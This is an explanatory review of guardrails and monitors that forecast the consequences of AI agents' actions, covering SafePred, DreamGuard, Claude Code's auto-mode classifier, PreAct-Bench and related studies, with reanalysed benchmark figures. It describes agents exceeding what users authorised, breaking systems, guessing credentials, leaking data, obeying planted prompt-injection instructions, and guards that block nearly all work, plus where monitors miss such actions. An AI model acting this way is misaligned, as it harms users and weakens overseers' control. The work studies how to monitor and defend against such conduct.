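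Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, replies that a neural network could learn to estimate the weights in advance and then answer quickly. More computation would bring its estimates closer to the exact posterior without new data, which could make the guardrail safer. This addresses the error in calculating the posterior, but even the exact posterior can be wrong about the world if the data are thin. Bengio also suggests using partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. He leaves open how to correct for the network's errors and how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

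*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls such a predictor a Scientist AI and proposes it as a guardrail for other AI systems. It also notes that the probability of harm given a scenario is undefined if the scenario itself has a probability of effectively zero. In such cases, it proposes rejecting questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could follow.

The 2026 paper, much of it by researchers at Bengio's organisation LawZero, develops this design. A network learns to estimate the posterior probability that a statement is true, using data that separate observed facts from people's claims. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The paper argues that the network is therefore unlikely to become dangerous by itself, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which nothing in its training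 favours. The paper sets out requirements for preparing the data but does not give a finished algorithm.

Its guardrail is also less cautious than the earlier approach because it applies the limit to the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability. For the folder, that would be the average of 0.005 rather than the worst case of 0.5. The safety argument is relative to that posterior and doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data, such as those of a robot that has only ever seen dry floors.

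## Predicting the consequences of software agents' actions

Suppose a software agent has to set up a Python project that needs a newer version of Python than the computer has. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which would keep the new version separate, so the agent upgrades the system's own Python. The project now runs, but the package manager and some critical services break because they depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

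Chen and colleagues use this case to explain why they built SafePred, their guardrail for agents that operate computers. A check of the proposed command alone would probably allow it as a routine upgrade. A Bayesian guardrail would need a weighted set of theories about what depends on the old version, which nobody has. But large language models have been trained on a lot of text about what goes wrong on computers, so SafePred uses one as its world model.

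### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred starts from safety documents written in ordinary prose. A language model extracts the rules, merges duplicates and puts each rule into a fixed format with definitions, a scope and a risk level. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the task. For their tests, Chen and colleagues took the other rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had a written description of the misconduct it would be tested on.

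Before each action, the world model receives the task, the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the rules, up to seven earlier steps and the agent's current plan. In a single response, it then writes:

1. a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen;
2. a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, block later steps or do something irreversible;
3. a list of the rules that the action would break, with reasons;
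4. advice on what to do instead, if it would break any.

If the resulting risk score is above 0.7, the agent has to revise its plan. In the paper's four detailed case studies, every rejected action scores 0.8 and every accepted one scores 0, so the score is effectively a yes-or-no verdict in those cases.

In one case, the agent had to write and test a script that makes a folder read-only. Running the script required an administrator password, and the world model predicted that the agent would type the word "password" at the prompt. That guess would probably fail, and a habit of guessing credentials could leave them in scripts or logs. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user.

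For the long-term forecast, Chen and colleagues ask the model to predict the eventual effect directly rather than one screen after another, because errors accumulate and an attacker can interfere at any point. This is simpler, but the forecast then depends on general knowledge and on what the recent steps show. For the Python upgrade, the model may correctly predict that such upgrades often break services, but its input doesn't list the services on this particular computer.

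In another case, which involved no danger, an agent kept reopening the same bookmark dialog without making progress. SafePred rejected the next attempt under the general rule and suggested the bookmark manager, which worked. So the guardrail also helps the agent do its job, which matters when interpreting its results.

### Compliance and success on two benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm is a set of tasks in desktop programs. The version they used covers misconduct by the agent itself and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads. WASP tests prompt injection on websites. The reported percentages imply that they used 100 OS-Harm tasks and 84 WASP tasks.

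| Guardrail | OS-Harm, complied with rules | OS-Harm, completed task | WASP, complied with rules | WASP, completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

HarmonyGuard, a 2025 system from some of the same researchers, checks the agent's output against written rules and suggests corrections, but does not forecast consequences. SafePred reduced violations from five to one on OS-Harm and from six to two on WASP, compared with the best alternative on each benchmark. The gain in completed tasks was larger, especially on WASP.

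A language model judged compliance on both OS-Harm and WASP. It also judged task completion on OS-Harm, while fixed rules were used to score task completion on WASP. If the guardrail and the judge both miss a delayed harm, the task counts as compliant.

How much of the improvement comes from recognising danger better? Chen and colleagues also had several guardrails label individual steps from recorded WASP runs. SafePred was right in 90.6% of cases, HarmonyGuard in 89.5%, and a safety classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in 89.4%. The classifier also had fewer false alarms, at 2.5% against SafePred's 4.5%. With so little difference in recognition, most of the benefit in live tasks probably comes from the advice and the revised plans. (Zhao and colleagues later measured the quality of forecasts separately from their use.)

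The protection raised average latency on OS-Harm from 78.5 to 232.6 seconds and almost doubled the number of tokens processed. HarmonyGuard took about as long. A smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained on forecasts from larger ones reached 94% compliance and completed 23% of the tasks. But its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so this result doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

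### Checking the long-term claim

The Python example illustrates delayed harm, which Chen and colleagues claim SafePred prevents better than guardrails without forecasts. To test this, they selected OS-Harm tasks in which, for example, an action could weaken human review or make later problems harder to detect. Their appendix lists 22 such tasks in two versions each, 44 in total, including changing file permissions, editing a disk partition and repairing code.

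The paper gives the results as percentages. Converted into numbers of tasks, they are:

| Guardrail | Complied, of 44 | Completed, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety prompt | 44 | 1 |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 41 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 (calculated) |

For SafePred, the paper prints a completion rate of 35.0%, but that would be 15.4 tasks. The correct number follows from the other results. SafePred completed 35 of all 100 tasks. It completed 42.9% of the 56 short-term tasks, which is 24. That leaves

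$$\frac{35-24}{44} = \frac{11}{44} = 25\%$$

For every other guardrail, the same subtraction gives exactly the printed long-term rate. Most likely, someone copied SafePred's overall figure into the long-term column. In the paper's table of long-term tests with parts of SafePred removed, the row for the full system also repeats the results for all 100 tasks.

On these numbers, SafePred prevented violations in three long-term tasks and completed one more task than the agent did without any guardrail. A difference of three in 44 could easily be due to chance. The general safety prompt also achieved full compliance, but the agent completed almost no tasks with it. SafePred's clearest advantage on these tasks is that it reached full compliance without reducing task completion.

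When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the results fell back to 41 compliant and 10 completed tasks, the same as with no guardrail. This is consistent with the long-term forecast mattering, but it depends on the same three tasks. They also acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly check whether individual actions follow the rules and rarely represent delayed harm. If an agent broke a service in such a test, no later stage would require that service.

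### DreamGuard's two risk scores

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the amount of computation these checks require. Its guardrail makes forecasts in numbers instead of words. The paper gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak a confidential document.

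A language model with 4 billion parameters, used without further training, converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. A small recurrent world model, similar in design to DreamerV3, combines these with its memory of earlier steps and predicts the next latent state. Its memory has a fixed size, so the world model doesn't have to reprocess the whole history before each action.

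From the predicted state, one harm predictor estimates whether the proposed action is itself hazardous, and another estimates whether the run is heading towards a hazard. Lin and colleagues first train the world model to predict a numerical summary of the next observation. They then train both predictors on labelled runs, adjusting parts of the world model at the same time so that the latent state keeps information about risk. If the first hazardous action is $d$ steps away, the target for the second predictor is

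$$y = e^{-(d-1)/1.5} \quad \text{for } d = 1, 2, 3$$

The target is 1 for the hazardous step and the step just before it, 0.51 for two steps before the hazard, and 0.26 for three steps before. All earlier steps have a target of 0.

At run time, the system smooths the second score in two ways, with a running average that fades slowly and an average over the last few steps. It then combines all three numbers with a rule called noisy-or. In its usual form, leaving out the weights, the rule is

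$$S = 1 - (1-p_{\text{hazard}})(1-p_{\text{running}})(1-p_{\text{recent}})$$

Scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.62. Several low scores can therefore trigger an alarm that none of them would trigger alone. DreamGuard interrupts the run by blocking the action if the immediate hazard score exceeds one threshold, or by putting it on hold if the combined score exceeds another.

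Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal calibration on safe runs. For the combined score, they note the highest value in each of $n$ safe runs, sort these values and choose the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false alarm rate. With 99 safe runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th lowest value, and a new safe run of the same kind has a chance of about 5% of reaching it. The camera-based filters used recorded hazards for calibration, which limited the share of hazards they missed. DreamGuard's calibration limits the share of safe runs it interrupts and guarantees nothing about misses.

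### Results beyond the training benchmark

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard only on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then tested it with the same thresholds on three benchmarks that mostly cover immediate hazards. AgentDojo covers prompt injection, Agent Security Bench covers direct and indirect attacks on agents, and ASSE-Security covers problems such as data leaks and misuse of credentials. The table lists recall and then the false alarm rate, both counted over whole runs, and its last column shows the strongest competitor on each benchmark.

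| Benchmark | DreamGuard | SafePred | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% / 3.7% | 37.0% / 44.4% | TRACES: 96.3% / 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% / 29.4% | 33.5% / 5.1% | AgentDoG-1.5: 76.6% / 19.6% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% / 13.6% | 37.5% / 1.2% | PolicyGuard: 54.4% / 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% / 9.8% | 14.7% / 30.8% | PolicyGuard: 85.1% / 32.5% |

On benchmarks other than the one it was trained on, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs and interrupted between 10% and 29% of the safe ones. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 had practically the same recall as DreamGuard, with fewer false alarms. DreamGuard's calibrated limit on false alarms no longer applies, because the new runs don't resemble those used to set the threshold. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the setting where the guardrail will be used.

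The SafetyDrift result also comes from a small test. All the detection rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, with one miss and one false alarm.

DreamGuard raised an alarm before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs and 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs. According to the paper, the 96.3% is the best result on SafetyDrift, but the corresponding rates for most competitors are consistent only with a test set of 31 runs, so DreamGuard and those competitors may have been tested on different data.

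On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's alarm came an average of 3.6 steps before the hazard, although its training target was above zero only for the last three steps. Some alarms must therefore have come at steps that the training rule counted as free of risk. DreamGuard may have learned to recognise the kinds of task that end badly, as well as signs that a hazard is near. That can still be useful, but it is less likely to apply to other tasks.

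Lin and colleagues illustrate accumulating risk with an example in which risk does not accumulate. An agent has to update a vulnerable software package, and for seven steps it only reads files and looks up information. The combined score rises to 0.34 at the second step, then falls to 0.007. At the eighth step, the one labeled hazardous, the agent contacts an external website and the score jumps to 0.92. DreamGuard stopped the action in time, but the earlier scores did not indicate that it was coming.

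### What each part of DreamGuard contributes

Lin and colleagues removed parts of the system and repeated the test on ASSE-Security:

| Version | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| Judges the present state, not the predicted one | 76.1% | 25.4% |
| No recurrent world model | 100% | 73.7% |
| No immediate hazard score | 37.5% | 7.1% |
| No accumulating risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% |
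| No smoothing over time | 70.1% | 10.9% |
| No initial training of the world model | 100% | 92.0% |
| No training on risk labels | 64.1% | 2.4% |

The second row is the most direct test of lookahead. Without the prediction, recall stayed almost the same but false alarms more than doubled. Some of the other rows are harder to interpret because recall and false alarms rise or fall together, as they would if someone moved the threshold. But one version flags every unsafe run and 92% of the safe ones, so it is clearly of little use.

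DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. In the same tests, SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds.

Lin and colleagues also tested the guardrails on a live agent, GPT-5.1, in 100 cases from ASSE-Security with simulated tools. Without a guardrail, 9 of the 48 unsafe cases ended safely, and the agent completed 49 of the 52 harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, the agent completed 47 harmless tasks, and 35 unsafe cases ended safely while 13 still ended in harm. With TS-Guard, the closest competitor, the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks, and 32 unsafe cases ended safely.

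### Two very different results for SafePred

SafePred reached 99% compliance on OS-Harm in Chen and colleagues' tests, but it flagged only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs in Lin and colleagues' tests. The first figure is a percentage of all tasks, including the roughly 87 in 100 where the agent would have behaved well without SafePred, while the second is a percentage of unsafe runs only. Raising compliance from 87 to 99 tasks in 100 still means preventing about 12 of 13 violations, so the different denominators explain only part of the gap.

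The tests also differ in how they use the guardrail. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafePred could influence a live agent at every step, and a task counted as compliant if its advice kept the agent from breaking the rules, even if it never identified the danger precisely. A recorded run cannot be changed, so a guardrail can only flag it or miss it. SafePred's verdicts also depend heavily on the rules it is given, which Chen and colleagues had prepared from each benchmark's paper. It was designed for descriptions of screens, whereas much of the later test data consists of calls to software tools.

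The live test by Lin and colleagues is a closer comparison, although the tasks and the agent were still different. With SafePred, the number of unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 9 to 20 of 48, but the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 49 to 35 of 52. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SafePred had increased task completion. Each team got the better result for its own system, so a test by researchers with no system of their own would be more informative than either team's.

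### Other guardrails that forecast

Three more systems from the summer of 2026 use forecasts at different points. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to summarise how a run will probably continue and then use that summary to judge the run. This reduced the average success rate of attacks on four benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places a world model on the server that provides an agent's tools, where it removes risky tools before the agent can choose them. With GPT-4o on the ToolEmu benchmark, the safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.99, while the utility score fell from 0.25 to 0.22. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) predicts a phone's next screen in words and refuses taps whose predicted consequences are dangerous. This raised a combined score for safety and usefulness from 0.191 to 0.596 for one agent.

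The JANUS tests also measured how much a better forecast could help. On LPS-Bench, a benchmark for long-range planning, the attack success rate was 16.3% when the trained guard judged without a forecast, 7.5% with its own forecast and 5.3% with a summary of what actually happened next. At least on that benchmark, the guard's own forecasts gave it most of the benefit that perfect ones would have.

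### The action check in Claude Code

All these results come from benchmarks, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published error rates for an action check that programmers use in their daily work. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, and users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a mode in which a language model makes most of these decisions instead of the user.

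The system allows harmless actions, such as reading files, without a check. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because users can review and reverse them. A classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its instructions tell it to judge what a command would actually do, however harmless the wording, but it doesn't write out a forecast of the next state. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents.

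More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs and changing shared systems without review. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't sway the classifier toward approving an action. Removing tool output keeps out instructions that an attacker may have planted there. But the classifier can then lack relevant facts. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

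Each check has up to two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. The second runs only if the first blocks the action. It reasons through the case and may then allow the action.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: misses | 6.6% | 17% |
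| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through about one in ten dangerous actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger correctly but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier might take this as consent to overwrite the shared history. Predicting consequences more accurately wouldn't prevent this kind of error.

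When the system blocks an action, the agent learns why and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user. A false alarm is therefore a relatively minor problem, since it usually means only one more attempt.

An outside stress test, known here only from a second-hand account in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, had much worse results. It used 128 scenarios that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions (81%) that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Among only the kinds of action that the classifier examines, it missed 70% of those that exceeded permission. The scenarios target the classifier's known weakness, so these figures don't represent everyday use, but they suggest that the 17% depends heavily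 on how clear the user's instructions are.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives some facts it previously lacked. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it gets the current state of the project's files. Before the agent uploads code, it gets the destination's visibility, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. After these and other changes, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never had access to some of those attacks.

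To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. However, they were working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

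Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a language model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

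## Whether agents act more safely when given forecasts

Most tests of predictive guardrails were run by the teams that built them and measure only how the task ended. Zhao and colleagues, who had no guardrail of their own to test, examined the steps between forecast and action. They studied whether forecasts make agents safer, whether the forecasts are right, and whether the agents' choices depend on what the forecasts contain.

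### No forecast, an optional forecast, or a forecast that can block

Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's private details. Without a forecast, it either notices the problem itself or publishes the report. With an optional forecast, it can use a world model to predict what would happen, but it may skip this step or ignore the prediction. With blocking, a guard checks each eligible action and stops the publication if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then has to propose another action, which the guard also checks.

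Zhao and colleagues ran these three conditions with four language models. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and world model. It gave a single answer that predicted the immediate effect of an action and summarised later risks, as in SafePred.

One test environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital office work with limits on which tools an agent may use, which resources it may open and where it may send information. The adherence score starts at 100 and falls with each violation of these limits. A separate completion score gives credit for both finished and partly finished work.

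| Model | Adherence: none / optional / blocking | Completion: none / optional / blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking raised adherence for all four models, by 3 to 10 points. Optional forecasts raised it slightly for two models and lowered it for the other two. With blocking, GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.8 points of adherence but lost 4.7 points of completion, and GLM-5.3-Flash gained 10.1 and lost 8.4. Qwen3.5-27B had the best trade-off, gaining 8.3 points of adherence and losing 1.2 points of completion.

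The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated from another of its experiments. The researchers paired Qwen3.5-27B with two other world models and measured a new baseline without forecasts each time. The three Qwen baselines should be the same, but they were 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from blocking is therefore not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Qwen's loss from optional forecasts seems more reliable, because adherence also fell with the other two world models, by 5.9 and 4.8 points. Blocking still helped with those world models, but only by 2.7 and 3.7 points.

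Blocking also uses many more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The average office task took about 135,000 tokens without forecasts, 288,000 with optional ones and 850,000 with blocking, which is 6.3 times as many as without forecasts. In the household tasks, blocking took 3.2 times as many.

### Household tasks

The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates chores such as cleaning an electric fan or pouring water near a power strip. A run counts as a confirmed safe success only if the agent finished the task and the benchmark could verify that it did so safely.

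| Model | No forecast | Optional forecast | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

Only Gemini improved with blocking, and even this result is doubtful. Its percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without forecasts and 31 in 94 with blocking. Safe successes barely changed, while scored runs fell by 40%. If the missing runs were mostly hard ones, their absence could explain the improvement. GLM's figures have the same weakness, with 43 safe successes in 152 scored runs without forecasts and 22 in 104 with blocking.

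GPT-5.6-Terra's rate fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it had an optional forecasting tool, although it never called the tool. Either mentioning the tool was enough to change its behaviour, or the rate varies by several points from run to run. In both cases, small differences in this table are weak evidence about the effect of forecasts.

### Agents that don't ask, or ask and gain nothing

Optional forecasts had a weak effect partly because agents often didn't request them. Agents consulted the world model at least once in 25% to 47% of runs on the office tasks and 0% to 16% of runs on the household tasks, depending on the model.

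When agents did consult it in the office tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten. But at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one, so a changed action is poor evidence that the agent has understood a warning. The exact rates are 12.5%, 20%, 16.67% and 0%, and the first three could each come from a single success, in eight, five and six cases respectively.

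The world model's errors could explain some of this. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed that explanation in part of their study, *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, by letting agents try out any move in an exact copy of the environment before making it. They tested nine models, all of which accept images as well as text, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

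Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate for six of the nine models, left one unchanged and raised two by one or two percentage points. GPT-4o used the simulator in 18% of tasks, and its success rate fell from 40% to 36%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Performance dropped further when the researchers required agents to simulate before acting.

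One exception was GPT-5, which reached the goal on the frozen lake in 89% of attempts with the simulator available and 77% without it, although it used the simulator in only a fifth of the attempts where it could. But many agents repeated the same simulations, kept revising their plans without acting on them, or misread the results. They also tended to test a single idea and look for confirmation instead of comparing several options. Success was lower when agents called the simulator more often, though this may be partly because they called it more on hard tasks.

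These were ordinary tasks without safety rules, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But the study shows that a perfect forecast can fail to help an agent that has not learned when to ask for it or how to use it.

### How accuracy can rise while recall falls

Real world models also make mistakes, and accuracy is a poor guide to them when harm is rare. It can even rise as a forecast reaches further ahead and misses more of the danger. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 steps are harmful. A world model first judges each step when the agent proposes it, and then tries to predict the same steps from several actions earlier. With invented numbers, the results might be:

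| Forecast | Harmful steps flagged, of 10 | Harmless steps flagged, of 990 | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent proposes the step | 8 | 30 | 96.8% | 80% |
| Several actions earlier | 2 | 8 | 98.4% | 20% |

The early forecast misses eight of the ten harmful steps but has the higher accuracy. If $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.01\,R + 0.99\,(1-F)$$

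Only 1% of the events are harmful, so the fall in recall from 80% to 20% lowers accuracy by just 0.6 percentage points, while eliminating 22 false alarms raises it by 2.2 points. A world model that warns less often about distant events will therefore look more accurate as long as most events are harmless.

Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of divergence when they tested seven world models on recorded runs. The models predicted up to six actions in the office tasks and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Warnings about later actions were also less likely to name a rule the action broke.

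Recall didn't decline in every case. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept comparatively stable recall when it predicted a later action directly, and some household results recovered at the third action. Recall also depended on the rules the world model received. It was particularly weak in household tasks when the model had only general safety advice or rules extracted from other tasks.

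Part of the drop in recall comes from the test's design. The world model has to predict whether a particular later action will be harmful, which means predicting both what the agent will do and what the effects will be. If the agent could reasonably have taken a safe route but took a dangerous one, even a good forecaster may miss it. A guard that checks every action has another chance to catch the dangerous step when the agent proposes it. The early forecast is essential only if it is too late to prevent the harm by then, as with the swinging bag of sweets.

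### Warning signs before anything unethical happens

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests early warning more directly. It contains 1,000 short runs, grouped in pairs that share a task, and one run in each pair ends in an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before that act. In one example, a university department publishes admission criteria, adjusts the weights in its scoring scheme and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they prepare for the covert selection of favoured candidates.

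The benchmark uses the F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Since half the runs end badly, a monitor that always raises the alarm has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. People scored 0.907. The top-ranked language model, Gemma3-27B, scored 0.839, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than both, but the researchers excluded it from the ranking because it had generated the runs. Three models trained as safety guardrails scored between 0.175 and 0.261, far below the 0.667 from always raising the alarm.

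All these scores come from an even mix of good and bad runs, but bad runs are much rarer in practice. The researchers therefore recalculated precision for a setting in which 8% of runs end badly. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms, but it missed 31% of the unethical runs. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but just 35% of its alarms would be correct. No model caught at least 75% of the unethical runs with a precision of at least 70%.

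Gemma3-27B's figures imply a false alarm rate of about 14%. If only 1% of runs ended badly, as in the example with 1,000 steps, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.861}{0.01\times 0.861+0.99\times 0.14}\approx 0.06$$

About 16 of every 17 alarms would then be false.

Letting a model reason before answering made its judgments worse. For Qwen3-30B, the F1 score fell from 0.796 to 0.588, and the share of missed cases rose from 27% to 52%. The models often judged each step in isolation or treated anything that looked like a formal procedure as trustworthy.

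The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers discarded annotators who scored below 0.3. The remaining annotators agreed only moderately. The runs are also synthetic and contain at most ten steps. Still, monitors did worse when individual steps looked more harmless and when they were given fewer steps, which is when early warning would be most useful.

### What happens when the forecasts are altered

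If agents use forecasts, corrupting the forecasts should make their behaviour worse. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the office tasks with blocking switched on. They altered the world model's feedback in five ways: removing the explanation, replacing it with unrelated text, garbling its key words, replacing it with empty filler of about the same length, or reversing the whole forecast so that dangerous actions appeared safe and safe ones dangerous. In another version, they replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

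For Qwen3.5-27B, the main results were:

| Feedback | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Adherence was even higher with the unrelated explanation than with the real one. The paper takes such results as evidence that the safety gain doesn't depend on the content of the forecast. But the researchers left the world model's risk judgment intact in every altered version except the inverted one, so the guard could still block dangerous actions even if the accompanying text was nonsense. The agent did lose advice on what to do instead, which probably explains most of the 10-point drop in completion.

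Removing, replacing or garbling the explanation raised adherence and lowered completion for GLM-5.3-Flash, as it did for Qwen, but lowered both scores for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The explanation seems to have contributed to safety, at least for Gemini.

Inverting the forecast tests the risk judgment itself. The guard allows the actions that the world model labels dangerous and blocks the rest, yet adherence rises to 90.1. In the example with 1,000 steps, a guard that normally flags 38 proposals would instead block the other 962. The agent can do hardly any work, so it seldom gets far enough to break a rule. Gemini scored a perfect 100 on adherence this way, but only 4.7 on completion.

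Adherence alone therefore can't distinguish a careful agent from one that does nothing. HarnessAudit's third score, which rates whether the agent's use of tools was appropriate and sufficient, didn't reveal the problem either, since it stayed at 88.6 for Qwen. Reporting completion next to adherence does reveal it, as does a joint measure such as confirmed safe success, on which an inactive agent scores zero. In the main results, some of GLM's 10-point gain in adherence from blocking may reflect work it no longer completed. Qwen's gain is harder to explain this way because its completion hardly changed.

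### Real outcomes instead of predictions

In the sandbox version, the guard runs the next action in a copy of the current environment instead of predicting its effects, then applies the available safety checks to the observed result. If prediction errors were the main obstacle, adherence should rise well above its level with normal forecasts.

Forecasts improved adherence for only one of the three models tested. Gemini's adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion rose slightly, from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen's adherence stayed about the same, as did GLM's, at 73.8 compared with 74.5.

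Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct information about one action doesn't keep the whole run safe, because the agent may disregard it in later decisions. Another possible cause of the result is that the sandbox missed some violations. A sandbox can detect a violation only if its checks cover the rule, and reading a file without permission may leave no visible damage. The experiment doesn't separate violations that the checks missed from those that the agent committed despite a correct warning.

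The recorded runs contain examples of both bad forecasts and bad use of forecasts. One agent drafted a compliance report and consulted the world model before filing it, because filing was irreversible. The model predicted zero risk, the agent took this as confirmation, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. In a household task, the guard correctly stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip and advised it to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator had no switch for the strip, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

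The warning came with an impossible remedy and delayed the dangerous action by only one step. A guard could avoid this by maintaining its original objection until something in the environment changes.

### Acting in spite of a visible warning

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise by themselves when they should not act. Each of the 263 items in its benchmark is a pair of nearly identical tasks. In one version, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a file marked "do not delete", means the agent should refuse or ask.

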